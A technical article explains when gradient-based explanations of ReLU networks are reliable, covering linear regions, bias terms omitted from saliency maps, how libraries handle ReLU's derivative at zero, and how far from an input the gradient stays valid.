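# Reliability of gradient-based explanations in piecewise-linear networks

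## What the gradient of a piecewise-linear network describes

A gradient-based explanation uses derivatives to explain a neural network's output. The network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a score, such as the score for the class "gazelle". The derivative for each number measures how fast the score changes as that number changes, and users take the numbers with the largest derivatives to be the ones that matter. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is far less computation than altering the inputs one at a time and rerunning the network. Researchers have explained image classifiers this way since the early 2010s and now apply the same idea to the internal components of language models.

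The reliability of a gradient-based explanation depends on the shape of the function the network computes. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into patches and the output follows one linear formula on each patch. The gradient is constant within a patch and jumps at its edge. It describes exactly how the output responds to input changes within the patch, but may not describe the response beyond it.

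### Regions, kinks and the local formula

The patches come from ReLU, the function max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, its bias, and applies ReLU to the result, called the pre-activation. A unit is on if its pre-activation is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

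A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Call the two units the sum unit and the difference unit. At the input (0.8, 0.6) their pre-activations are 0.4 and 0.2, so both are on, and the output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. As long as both units stay on, ReLU changes nothing, and one can simply delete it from the formula:

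f(x1, x2) = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = x1 + 3x2 − 2

The gradient here is (1, 3), and the constant is −2. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same units are on, so one such formula holds throughout the region. This network has four linear regions.

| Sum unit | Difference unit | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + 3x2 − 2 | (1, 3) |
| on | off | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 | (2, 2) |
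| off | on | −x1 + x2 | (−1, 1) |
| off | off | 0 | (0, 0) |

The regions meet along the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2. The points on these lines are kinks. The formulas on the two sides agree there, so the output is continuous, but the gradient jumps. For example, crossing the line x1 = x2 from (0.8, 0.6) changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (2, 2). On the line itself, the derivative does not exist, and the software returns a substitute.

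The same deletion works at any depth. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write it with matrices. Fix a pattern of on and off units, and replace the ReLUs of each layer by a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. With two hidden layers, weight matrices A1, A2, A3 and biases b1, b2, b3, the network becomes

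f(x) = A3 D2 (A2 D1 (A1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

and multiplying out gives f(x) = w·x + b, where

w = A3 D2 A2 D1 A1

b = A3 D2 A2 D1 b1 + A3 D2 b2 + b3

This is exact. The matrices D1 and D2 are constant within a region, so w is the gradient at every interior point of it. Each entry of w can also be computed by multiplying the weights along each route from that input to the output that passes only through units that are on, then adding the products. In the small network, x2 reaches the output through the sum unit with weight 1 × 2 and through the difference unit with weight (−1) × (−1), so its entry in w is 3.

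Each region is defined by linear inequalities, one per unit, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, shows that a first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane, but a deeper unit's switching surface can bend where it crosses that of an earlier unit. It bends because crossing the earlier surface changes the linear formula that feeds the deeper unit.

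Stargalla and colleagues identify six definitions of "linear region" that do not coincide. Some depend on which units are active and others only on the resulting function. These can differ because a unit can switch on or off without creating a kink in the output if other units cancel its effect. One of their examples, a small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), has seven patterns of active units, five of which cover any area, but only three distinct linear formulas. The definition by active units is convenient for reading gradients because the pattern fixes both w and b. Explaining a large network by listing its regions is hopeless, however, because even counting them exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. The gradient supplies the formula only for the region that contains the given input.

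### Saliency maps, gradient×input and the missing constant

A saliency map gives each input feature a score meant to show how much that feature matters to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) justifies using the gradient for this by starting with a linear model. If a class score is w·x + b, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep classifier's score is not linear, so the paper approximates it near the image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. Large values then mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. For a ReLU network, the linear function is exact throughout the region around the image, which makes the argument stronger than the paper's presentation suggests. Saliency maps of this kind usually show absolute values, which hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. In the running example,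 the map is (1, 3).

Gradient×input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature and keeps the sign. At (0.8, 0.6) it gives (0.8, 1.8). Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that, in the general form of this score, a feature ranks high only if it differs from a reference value and the output is sensitive to it. Gradient×input uses zero as the reference, so a black pixel stored as 0 scores zero, however much the classifier depends on its being black.

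The gradient and gradient×input can rank features in opposite orders even when the model is linear. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that forecasts capital from two investments as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2. The gradient is almost ten times larger for x2, which is the right comparison for deciding where to put the next dollar. To explain where the forecast total of $115,000 came from, the right score is gradient×input, which attributes $105,000 to x1 and $10,000 to x2.

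Neither score includes the constant b. In the running example, gradient×input sums to 2.6, but the output is 0.6. The difference of −2 is the sum unit's bias, −1, times its outgoing weight, 2. Changing that bias to −0.9 raises the output at (0.8, 0.6) from 0.6 to 0.8 but leaves both scores unchanged. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives an extreme case, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the constant makes up the entire output and the only input gets no credit.

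Leaving the constant out of a saliency map does no harm in a plain linear model, where the constant belongs to no feature. But in a ReLU network, the constant changes from region to region. In the small example, it is −2 while the sum unit is on and 0 while it is off. The inputs determine which constant applies, so a map without it omits part of what the inputs do. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map can both depend only on the current region's formula and allow the output to be recovered from the map and the input, because a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters and a map has only D numbers.

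Their remedy is to report the biases as well. For any ReLU network,

output = (gradient with respect to the inputs)·(inputs) + (gradient with respect to the biases)·(biases)

and the second term is the constant b, split up unit by unit. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) works this out for a photograph of a gazelle that the image classifier VGG-16 scores at 23.7 for the correct class; a complete account of the 23.7 needs attributions to biases as well as to pixels. Only in a network without biases does gradient×input add up to the output by itself. There, doubling the input doubles the output, and the constant is zero in every region.

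Several other attribution methods stay close to gradient×input. Ancona and colleagues prove that one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers in shares, is identical to gradient×input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a broader result for smooth functions. It covers any method that is linear in the model, gives zero to features without effect, and has scores that sum to the difference in output between the input and a chosen baseline. The scores equal the gradient times the distance from that baseline, plus a remainder that is bounded by the function's curvature under a mild continuity condition. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks over ever narrower widths. But the curvature of a smoothed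 kink grows without limit as the width shrinks, and so does the bound, so the theorem gives little information about the size of the remainder for ReLU networks.

### Which networks qualify

The exact formula covers the standard VGG and ResNet image classifiers at inference, when they classify rather than train. Convolutions are weighted sums, and a ResNet's skip connections are additions. Max pooling passes on the largest of a few values, so it is locally linear except where values tie for largest. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, uses stored averages at inference, so it multiplies by a fixed factor and adds a fixed constant. Srinivas and Fleuret count these constants among the biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit biases.

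*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) numerically compares the sum of gradient×input and the bias term with the network's output and finds agreement to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. It warns that the network has to be in evaluation mode, because dropout randomly switches off a different set of units on each pass, so the two sides of the equation belong to different networks. During training, the normalisation also depends on the other images in the batch.

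The formula applies to the class score, or logit, but not to the probability that a final softmax computes from all the scores. Softmax is curved and flattens when the classifier is nearly certain, so the gradient of a probability can shrink towards zero for the images that the network classifies most confidently.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not piecewise linear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture of the Llama models, which Qwen and Mistral largely share. Normalisation divides each activation vector by its length, and attention passes products of activations through a softmax. The feed-forward blocks multiply one linear function of the activation by SiLU of another. SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z) is a smooth curve with no straight pieces, and GELU, which other models use instead, is also smooth.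 The gradient of such a model changes with every step in the input, however small.

Without the linearity, gradient×input values can no longer be read as contributions that add up to the output. The network computes its output scores by normalising the final activation vector and then applying a linear map with no constant term. Lengthening that vector without changing its direction leaves its normalised version unchanged, so each score's derivative in that direction is zero. Gradient×activation, summed over the vector, is therefore zero for every output score, high or low.

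Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, tested whether a matrix of derivatives multiplied by the input reproduces the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The ordinary matrix of derivatives did not. Golden then froze the nonlinear factors (the gates, the divisors in the normalisation, the attention weights) at their values for one particular text and differentiated what was left. That matrix reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. Despite the phrase "locally linear" in the title, the match holds only at that text and not in its neighbourhood, as Golden acknowledges. For example, SiLU has the value 0.731 at z = 1. With the sigmoid frozen, the slope is also 0.731, so slope times input gives the value exactly, whereas the true slope is 0.928. When z rises to 1.1, the value goes up by 0.094; the true slope predicts 0.093 and the frozen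 slope 0.073. The frozen slope therefore reproduces the value but predicts changes in it poorly, whereas in a ReLU network one gradient does both within a region, once the constant is added.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can nevertheless bring kinks back into transformers. An SAE is a trained model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It computes a score for each feature, sets most scores to zero, and adds up the remaining directions, weighted by their scores. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE is linear plus a constant on each of many regions under all three common rules for zeroing scores: ReLU, JumpReLU (which zeroes everything below a threshold) and TopK (which keeps the K largest scores). Replacing the original activation with an SAE's reconstruction therefore adds switching points to a model that had none.

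With ReLU, the reconstruction has a kink at these switching points but stays continuous. With TopK, or with JumpReLU at a threshold above zero, it jumps. For example, if K = 1 and two features have scores of 3.0 and 2.9, raising the lower score to 3.1 makes the other feature drop abruptly from 3.0 to zero. The gradient on either side of the switch does not reflect this drop. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes ReLU features, which depend only on their own scores, from TopK features, which can turn off because a competing feature's score rose.

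### Three questions people put to a gradient

Much disagreement over gradient-based explanations comes from confusing three questions: how a tiny change to a feature affects the output, how removing the feature affects the output, and what the network has learned to use.

The gradient exactly describes how the output responds to changes small enough to keep the input in the same linear region. At (0.8, 0.6), adding 0.01 to x1 raises the output by 0.01, and adding 0.01 to x2 raises it by 0.03. The size of the region varies from input to input.

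Removing a feature is a larger change to the input than the small ones a gradient describes. A network needs a value for every input, so one has to choose a replacement, usually zero or, in an image, a grey patch. This procedure is called occlusion. On the running example, it gives different values from gradient×input.

| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Fall in output on setting that feature alone to 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

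The discrepancy for x2 arises because the sum unit switches off partway through the change. The output falls at rate 3 as x2 drops from 0.6 to 0.2, where the unit switches off, and then at rate 1 until x2 reaches 0, for a total fall of 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4. Had the replacement value been 0.5 instead of 0, no unit would have switched, and the gradient would have predicted the fall of 0.3 exactly. The features also interact. Setting both to zero lowers the output by only 0.6, less than removing x2 alone, so even the exact effects of removing each feature separately do not add up to the effect of removing both. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a photograph of a bicycle, which remains recognisable when any single pixel is removed but much less so when all the pixels of a wheel are removed.

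Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions about what to compare with and which changes to consider. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement need not be error, because according to Ancona and colleagues, local and removal-type scores have different purposes and converge only when the model is linear.

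The removal question also applies to internal activations. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Because each replacement requires a run of the network, researchers often estimate the change from a gradient, a shortcut called attribution patching. This estimate has the weakness shown in the table, because it applies one slope over a distance on which the slope may change.

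A gradient at one input is only indirect evidence of what the network has learned to use, which depends on training and on many inputs. In the small network, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1, 2, −1 or 0, depending on the region. Whether the network "uses" x1, and in which direction, depends on where its inputs usually fall. Samek and colleagues mention medical images in which flaws in image quality happen to correlate with the diagnosis. The claim that the classifier relies on such a flaw covers all the patients, but the gradient at one image gives only the classifier's response to the flawed pixels in that image.

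The equation f(x) = w·x + b holds exactly even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so reconstructing the output perfectly is not evidence that a map shows anything the network learned. Sarpong and Commey also caution about cause and effect outside the network. A clinical model may respond strongly to a blood value, and the gradient will measure that response correctly. But the gradient doesn't show whether a drug that lowers the value would make the patient healthier. The drug might not even change the model's prediction by the amount the gradient implies, because other values may shift too. Both effects depend on the patient's physiology, which the network's weights don't contain.

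## Checking which derivative the software returns at a kink

The small network has no gradient at a kink, but PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main libraries for building and differentiating networks, return one there without a warning. The value they return depends on a convention that each library's programmers chose. The convention does not matter for most inputs, because they do not lie exactly on a kink. But people who explain networks often pick special inputs, most commonly the input of all zeros.

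In the running example, the input (0, 0) lies on a kink because the difference unit's pre-activation is exactly 0. The sum unit is off, with a pre-activation of −1. If the software uses s as the derivative of ReLU at zero, backpropagation gives the gradient −s × (1, −1) = (−s, s). This is (−1, 1) when s = 1, but (0, 0) when s = 0, so that neither input appears to matter.

### Subgradients and Clarke's generalised gradient

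For a convex function, a subgradient at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Any s from 0 to 1 is therefore a subgradient of ReLU at zero. But networks are rarely convex. For example, the difference unit enters the output as −ReLU(z), which has no such line at zero.

Clarke's generalised gradient covers these cases. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018) defines it as the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable. In a piecewise-linear network, those limits are the gradients of the regions that meet at the point. The two regions that meet at (0, 0) have gradients (0, 0) and (−1, 1), so the Clarke set is the segment between them, which contains (−s, s) for every s from 0 to 1. Writers on deep learning usually call any member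 of this set a subgradient.

A subgradient can legitimately stand in for the derivative, but it does not predict the response in every direction. Raising x1 from 0 to 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, while lowering x1 to −0.1 leaves the output unchanged, so no single slope fits both changes. Anyone who explains an output at a kink therefore has to choose a direction first. On the path from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), for example, the difference unit turns on immediately, so the right gradient is (−1, 1).

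### What the libraries return

PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow all use s = 0, so they return (0, 0) at (0, 0). PyTorch's documented rule is to use an operation's derivative where it exists and otherwise, if the operation is convex, the subgradient of smallest norm, which is 0 for ReLU at zero. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)* concludes that the developers apply this rule by hand to each operation. The JAX documentation also gives 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero, and *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) reports the same for TensorFlow.

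Max pooling has a kink wherever two or more values tie for largest. For four equal values, the Clarke set contains every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among them. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) compares two choices. The libraries' pooling layers give all the weight to the first tied value, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the smallest-norm rule splits it evenly, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Neither predicts the effect of changing one value, since raising any of the four raises the maximum by the same amount, while lowering only one leaves the maximum unchanged.

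The software's choice of derivative at a kink can show up in a saliency map. Where a patch of the image is flat, neighbouring units often have equal positive values, and the pooling layer then passes the whole gradient to the top-left position of each window. The resulting pattern comes from the order in which the software scans the window. Ties at zero are harmless because, when every unit in a window is off, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by ReLU's derivative, which is 0.

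The convention varies even within PyTorch. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, taking the minimum or maximum over all elements spreads the gradient across the tied elements. Taking it along one dimension also returns a position, and the gradient goes only to the element at that position. Two ways of coding the same operation can therefore produce different maps.

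### Returned values that are not subgradients

The values above all belong to the Clarke set, but Kakade and Lee show that the software can also return a value outside it, even for the function x. Written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), this function has derivative 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the software computes s − (−s) = 2s, which is 0 with the default s = 0. For 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which also equals x, PyTorch and TensorFlow return 10 at that point.

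The error comes from the pattern of active units. At every x other than 0, exactly one of the two units is on. At 0, the software treats both as off if s = 0 and both as on if s = 1, and neither pattern occurs in any region of the function. Setting s = 1/2 happens to give the right derivative for both formulas, but not for ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. Its computed derivative at 0 is s² + s, which is 1 only if s = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, so no single value of s works for every program.

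Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, point out that automatic differentiation acts on programs, and different programs for the same function can have different computed derivatives. For example, ReLU(−t) + t equals ReLU(t), but at t = 0 TensorFlow returns a derivative of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Subtracting ReLU(t) from ReLU(−t) + t gives a program that always outputs 0 but has a computed derivative of 1 at t = 0. A saliency map computed at t = 0 would give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output.

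The gradient the software computes belongs to a conservative field, a notion from *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019). A conservative field assigns a set of vectors to each point. If one picks a vector from the set at each point along a path, multiplies it by the step taken there, and adds up the products, the total is the change in the function, whichever vectors one picks. For the function x, one conservative field contains only the slope 1 away from zero and every slope from 0 to 2 at zero. The extra slopes don't change the total because a path covers no distance at a single point. Integrating the computed gradient from a zero baseline therefore still accounts for the whole change in output, though the split among features can depend on s if the entire path lies on a kink.

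Bolte and Pauwels also prove that every conservative field equals the ordinary gradient except on a set of zero volume. This does not rule out errors at every number a computer can represent, because those numbers also form a set of zero volume. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, construct a program that computes x plus a constant, but whose computed slope is wrong at every one of those numbers.

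The program is contrived, but for ordinary networks they prove that if every unit has its own bias, automatic differentiation with respect to the weights and biases returns the true derivative wherever it exists and a Clarke subgradient elsewhere. A saliency map, however, needs derivatives with respect to the input, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose the two units in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) each have a bias equal to 0. Changing the biases can switch the units separately, but changing x switches them together, and the computed input derivative at x = 0 is still 2s.

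Kakade and Lee's remedy does work for inputs. It picks a random direction and, at each switch, follows the branch that a tiny step in that direction would take. Under a condition on how the library codes its branches, it returns a Clarke subgradient with probability 1 and takes at most six times as much computation as evaluating the function. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, a step to either side turns on one unit, so the derivative comes out as 1.

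### How often a unit lands exactly on zero

Rounding can make a pre-activation exactly 0 during training, which would almost never happen in exact arithmetic with random starting weights. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a small network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using the same starting weights and batches but setting s = 0 in one copy and s = 1 in the other. In 32-bit arithmetic, the libraries' default, the copies stayed identical until iteration 65, when a unit in the first hidden layer received exactly 0 and their weights began to drift apart. The copies did not diverge in 64-bit arithmetic.

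To estimate how common this is, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. They ran MNIST through the network with each set and compared the weight gradients for the two values of s.

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight draws for which at least one batch's gradient changed | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of all batches whose gradient changed | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
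| Median change in those batches, as a multiple of the s = 0 gradient | 117 | 25 | 0 |

The 40% is the chance that a zero occurs anywhere in the dataset. The explanation of a single image depends on the rate per image, which is far lower. If zeros occur independently across images, 40% corresponds to roughly one image in 100,000.

The other two rows look less reliable. MNIST has 70,000 images, so if 40% of the draws have at least one changed batch, at least 0.0006% of batches must change, even with one image per batch. A single unit at zero is also unlikely to change a batch's gradient by 25 times the gradient's size. Bertoin and colleagues attached an erratum to a later version of the paper, and readers who need the exact figures should check them against it.

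In most of their experiments, they trained fully connected networks, VGG11, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on image datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, and s = 0 generally gave the best accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet50 reached about 75% with s = 0 but 63% and 55% in two runs with s = 1. Batch normalisation or 64-bit arithmetic removed the effect for VGG11 on CIFAR10. Martorella and Ramírez (2023), in *[Re]: Numerical Influence of ReLU'(0) on Backpropagation*, repeated some of the work in 16 and 32 bits and extended it to another image classifier, MobileNetV3. They too found that s affects the trained weights, and MobileNetV3 performed better and more stably with the default.

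The losses in accuracy do not carry over to explanations, because they build up over many updates and an explanation usually takes one backward pass through a finished network. But that pass uses the same rule for ReLU's derivative at zero, so a unit at exactly 0 can change a saliency map just as it changes a weight gradient, and such units are more common at low precision. Boustany finds that the effect of the rule for max-pooling ties also depends on precision. The rule changed the gradient substantially in 16 bits throughout the weight space he sampled, but only by the size of rounding errors in 64 bits.

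### Where exact zeros come from in interpretability work

An all-zero baseline is the most obvious input that puts units exactly at the kink. Each first-layer unit's input is just its bias, so a unit without a bias gets exactly 0. In a network with no biases, every unit in every layer is at zero. If the software uses the default derivative at the kink, s = 0, the gradient is zero however deep the network is. With s = 1, the gradient is the product of all the weight matrices, as though every unit were on. Padding and black borders have the same effect locally, because a convolution over a patch of zeros outputs only its bias.

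Zero ablation, which sets an internal value to zero to see what it contributes, can put a unit on its kink. The sum unit feeds the output with weight 2. If a researcher sets its pre-activation to 0, the software computes the output's derivative with respect to that pre-activation as 2s, which is 0 by default. Yet restoring the pre-activation to 0.4 would raise the output by 0.8. Zeroing the value after the ReLU avoids the problem, because the derivative with respect to that value is 2 for every s.

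Low precision can make a unit's input exactly zero when the true value is not. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. At the input (0.8, 0.7999), the difference unit should receive 0.0001 and be on, which makes the gradient (1, 3). But both inputs round to the same 16-bit number, so the unit receives 0 and the software returns (2, 2).

Many language models also run in 16-bit formats, so a feature's score in a ReLU sparse autoencoder attached to one can land on a kink in the same way.

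### A test for dependence on the convention

Computing the gradient with s = 0 and again with s = 1 shows whether the convention matters for a given explanation. There is no need to modify the library. Bertoin and colleagues note that one can replace ReLU(z) by

ReLU(z) + s·(ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) + z)

The bracket is always zero, so the network's output stays the same, but at z = 0 the library's own rules now return s. One should then repeat both runs in 64 bits, starting from the original input, since rounding the input to 16 bits removes the difference that the test is meant to recover.

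| Input | s = 0, 16 bits | s = 1, 16 bits | s = 0, 64 bits | s = 1, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (0.8, 0.7999) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The disagreement at (0.8, 0.7999) disappears in 64-bit precision, so rounding caused it and the 64-bit gradient is the right one to report. But the disagreement at (0, 0) remains because that input lies on a kink. In that case, one can report the gradient a small step away in the direction of interest, or both values if there is no such direction.

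Very small disagreements mean little. Boustany subtracted one program for computing the maximum from another. With four tied values of 1.4, the derivative of the difference was about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, while exact arithmetic gives 0. Some GPU operations also vary slightly from run to run, so it helps to run s = 0 twice and compare other disagreements with the difference between those two runs.

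The test can miss a kink when the effects of s cancel. For example, the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a computed derivative of s − s = 0 at zero for every s, although its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Listing the units whose pre-activation is exactly 0 catches this case. Max-pooling ties need a separate check, because s does not affect how the software divides the gradient among tied values.

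### When the output itself jumps

A network's output is continuous at a ReLU or max-pooling kink, but it can be discontinuous in a mixture of experts. Such a network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each input. Under hard routing, only the highest-scoring experts run, so the output can change abruptly where two scores tie. Clarke's definition does not apply at such a jump, because it requires a function whose rate of change stays bounded.

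*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) uses a construction that Filippov developed for discontinuous systems. For each region that meets at a given point, it pairs the output value with the gradient, then takes all weighted averages of these pairs. The value the software assigns exactly on the boundary does not affect the result. Inside a region, the construction gives the ordinary gradient, and where the network is continuous, it contains the Clarke set.

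In their example, a router chooses the expert z + 1 for positive z and the expert 2z − 1 for negative z. The output approaches −1 from the left of zero and 1 from the right, so the Filippov set of outputs at zero is the interval from −1 to 1. The slopes, 2 on the left and 1 on the right, do not reflect this jump. Moving z from −0.01 to 0.01 raises the output by 2.03, whereas the slope at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.04. Recomputing the gradient with another s would not reveal the jump, since no ReLU is at zero, but checking the gap between the router's top scores would. TopK autoencoders have the same kind of jump. The Filippov set describes the ambiguity at the boundary, but the user still has to decide which gradient to report.

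Gibaru and Nyiri also measured how easily explanations of the image classifier VGG-16 change near kinks. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the input and compared several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The form that equals gradient×input in this network changed by 1.5%, and the others changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that gradient×input jumps at an isolated ReLU kink, while a rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions stays continuous there. Any of the rules can jump when a different input becomes the largest in a max-pooling window. If the noise had left every unit on the same side of its kink, gradient×input would have changed by only about 0.001%, so some units must have switched sides. An input can therefore pass the test for exact zeros and still be extremely close to a kink.

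## Measuring how far from the input the gradient holds

The gradient at an input is certain to give the exact effect of any change smaller than the distance to the nearest kink. One can calculate this distance in a ReLU network.

### The distance to the nearest kink

Within a linear region, the pre-activation of every hidden unit is a linear function of the input, however deep the unit lies. Suppose a unit's pre-activation at the input x is z, and the gradient of z with respect to the input is g. At a nearby input x + d, the pre-activation is z + g·d. The unit switches where this sum is zero, which is a hyperplane. The shortest way from x to the hyperplane runs parallel to g and has length |z| / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the vector g. The nearest of these hyperplanes sets the limit:

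distance to the nearest kink = smallest value of |z| / ‖g‖ over all hidden units

At (0.8, 0.6), the sum unit has z = 0.4 and g = (1, 1), so its hyperplane is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28 away. The difference unit has z = 0.2 and g = (1, −1), so its hyperplane is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 away. The nearest kink is therefore at (0.7, 0.7), and the gradient is (1, 3) at every input closer to (0.8, 0.6) than that point.

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove the formula for networks of any depth. A deeper unit follows the linear function it has at x only until an earlier unit switches, so part of its calculated hyperplane may not exist. This does not affect the minimum, because the straight line from x to a non-existent part crosses another unit's switching surface first. The formula gives the distance to the first switch, but a switch need not change the output's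 gradient, so the gradient may hold beyond that distance. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) use the same formula and prove that, with random weights, a switch creates a kink in the output with probability 1 if a route of active units connects the switching unit to the output.

Max pooling adds terms to the formula: for each window, the gap between the largest value and each of the others, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The formula also works with other measures of change. If every input may change by up to a fixed amount, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries replaces the length of g. In the example, this gives a limit of 0.2/2 = 0.1 for each input.

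### What the calculation costs, and cheaper checks

One forward pass gives z for every unit, but the formula also needs g for every unit, and a separate backward pass for each would take far too long in a large network. Lee and colleagues instead make a copy of the network with each unit fixed on or off, as it is at x. The copy is linear, so feeding it a vector of zeros, then a vector with a single 1, and subtracting the first result from the second gives the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to the input set to 1. A network with D inputs needs D + 1 such passes, which can run in parallel. On an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, a training step that used these gradients ran about 12 times as fast as with backpropagation. For a ResNet with about 270,000 inputs, Lee and colleagues considered the calculation impractical without a cluster of GPUs.

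Users often have a particular change d in mind, such as greying out a patch of an image, and then only the kinks in that direction matter. One extra forward pass, at x + d, shows whether the gradient holds for the whole change. If the same units are on at x and x + d, the output is linear between them, because linear regions are convex. If not, running the linear copy on x and x + d shows how fast each pre-activation changes in the direction d, and so which unit switches first. In the running example, lowering x2 raises the difference unit's pre-activation and reduces the sum unit's pre-activation from 0.4 at rate 1. The gradient therefore holds until x2 has fallen by 0.4, almost three times the distance to the nearest kink.

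If no particular change to the input is of interest, one can compare its gradient with the gradients at nearby inputs. For the ResNet, Lee and colleagues drew 8,000 random images in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 8/256. They summed the absolute differences between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the original. This sum is hard to interpret without the size of the original gradient, so it helps to divide it by the sum of that gradient's absolute entries. In the running example, when the gradient changes from (1, 3) to (2, 2), the absolute differences sum to 2 and the original entries sum to 4, a change of 50%.

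Unlike the distance formula, this comparison distinguishes a kink that hardly alters the gradient from one that reverses it. But a random sample can miss the worst case. Lee and colleagues searched for it with a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidates and recombines the best ones. The usual gradient-based search fails because the gradient is constant within each region and so doesn't indicate which direction to search.

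### How densely the kinks lie

Lee and colleagues found a median distance of 0.0006 to the nearest kink in an ordinary fully connected MNIST classifier. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a linear region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one grey level moves the image by 0.004, more than six times that distance, although the move is usually not straight towards the nearest kink. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) likewise reports that the regions of normally trained networks are too small to give a meaningful guarantee that the prediction is stable.

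Both papers propose training methods that enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues' method raised the median distance for MNIST to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.030 with accuracy at 97%. It helped the ResNet much less, reducing the median change in the gradient at nearby images by only about 6%.

A deep network can have so many linear regions that the gradient may hold only very close to the input, but such networks need finely tuned weights. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that a deep network can divide its input space into exponentially many regions. In one known construction, 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

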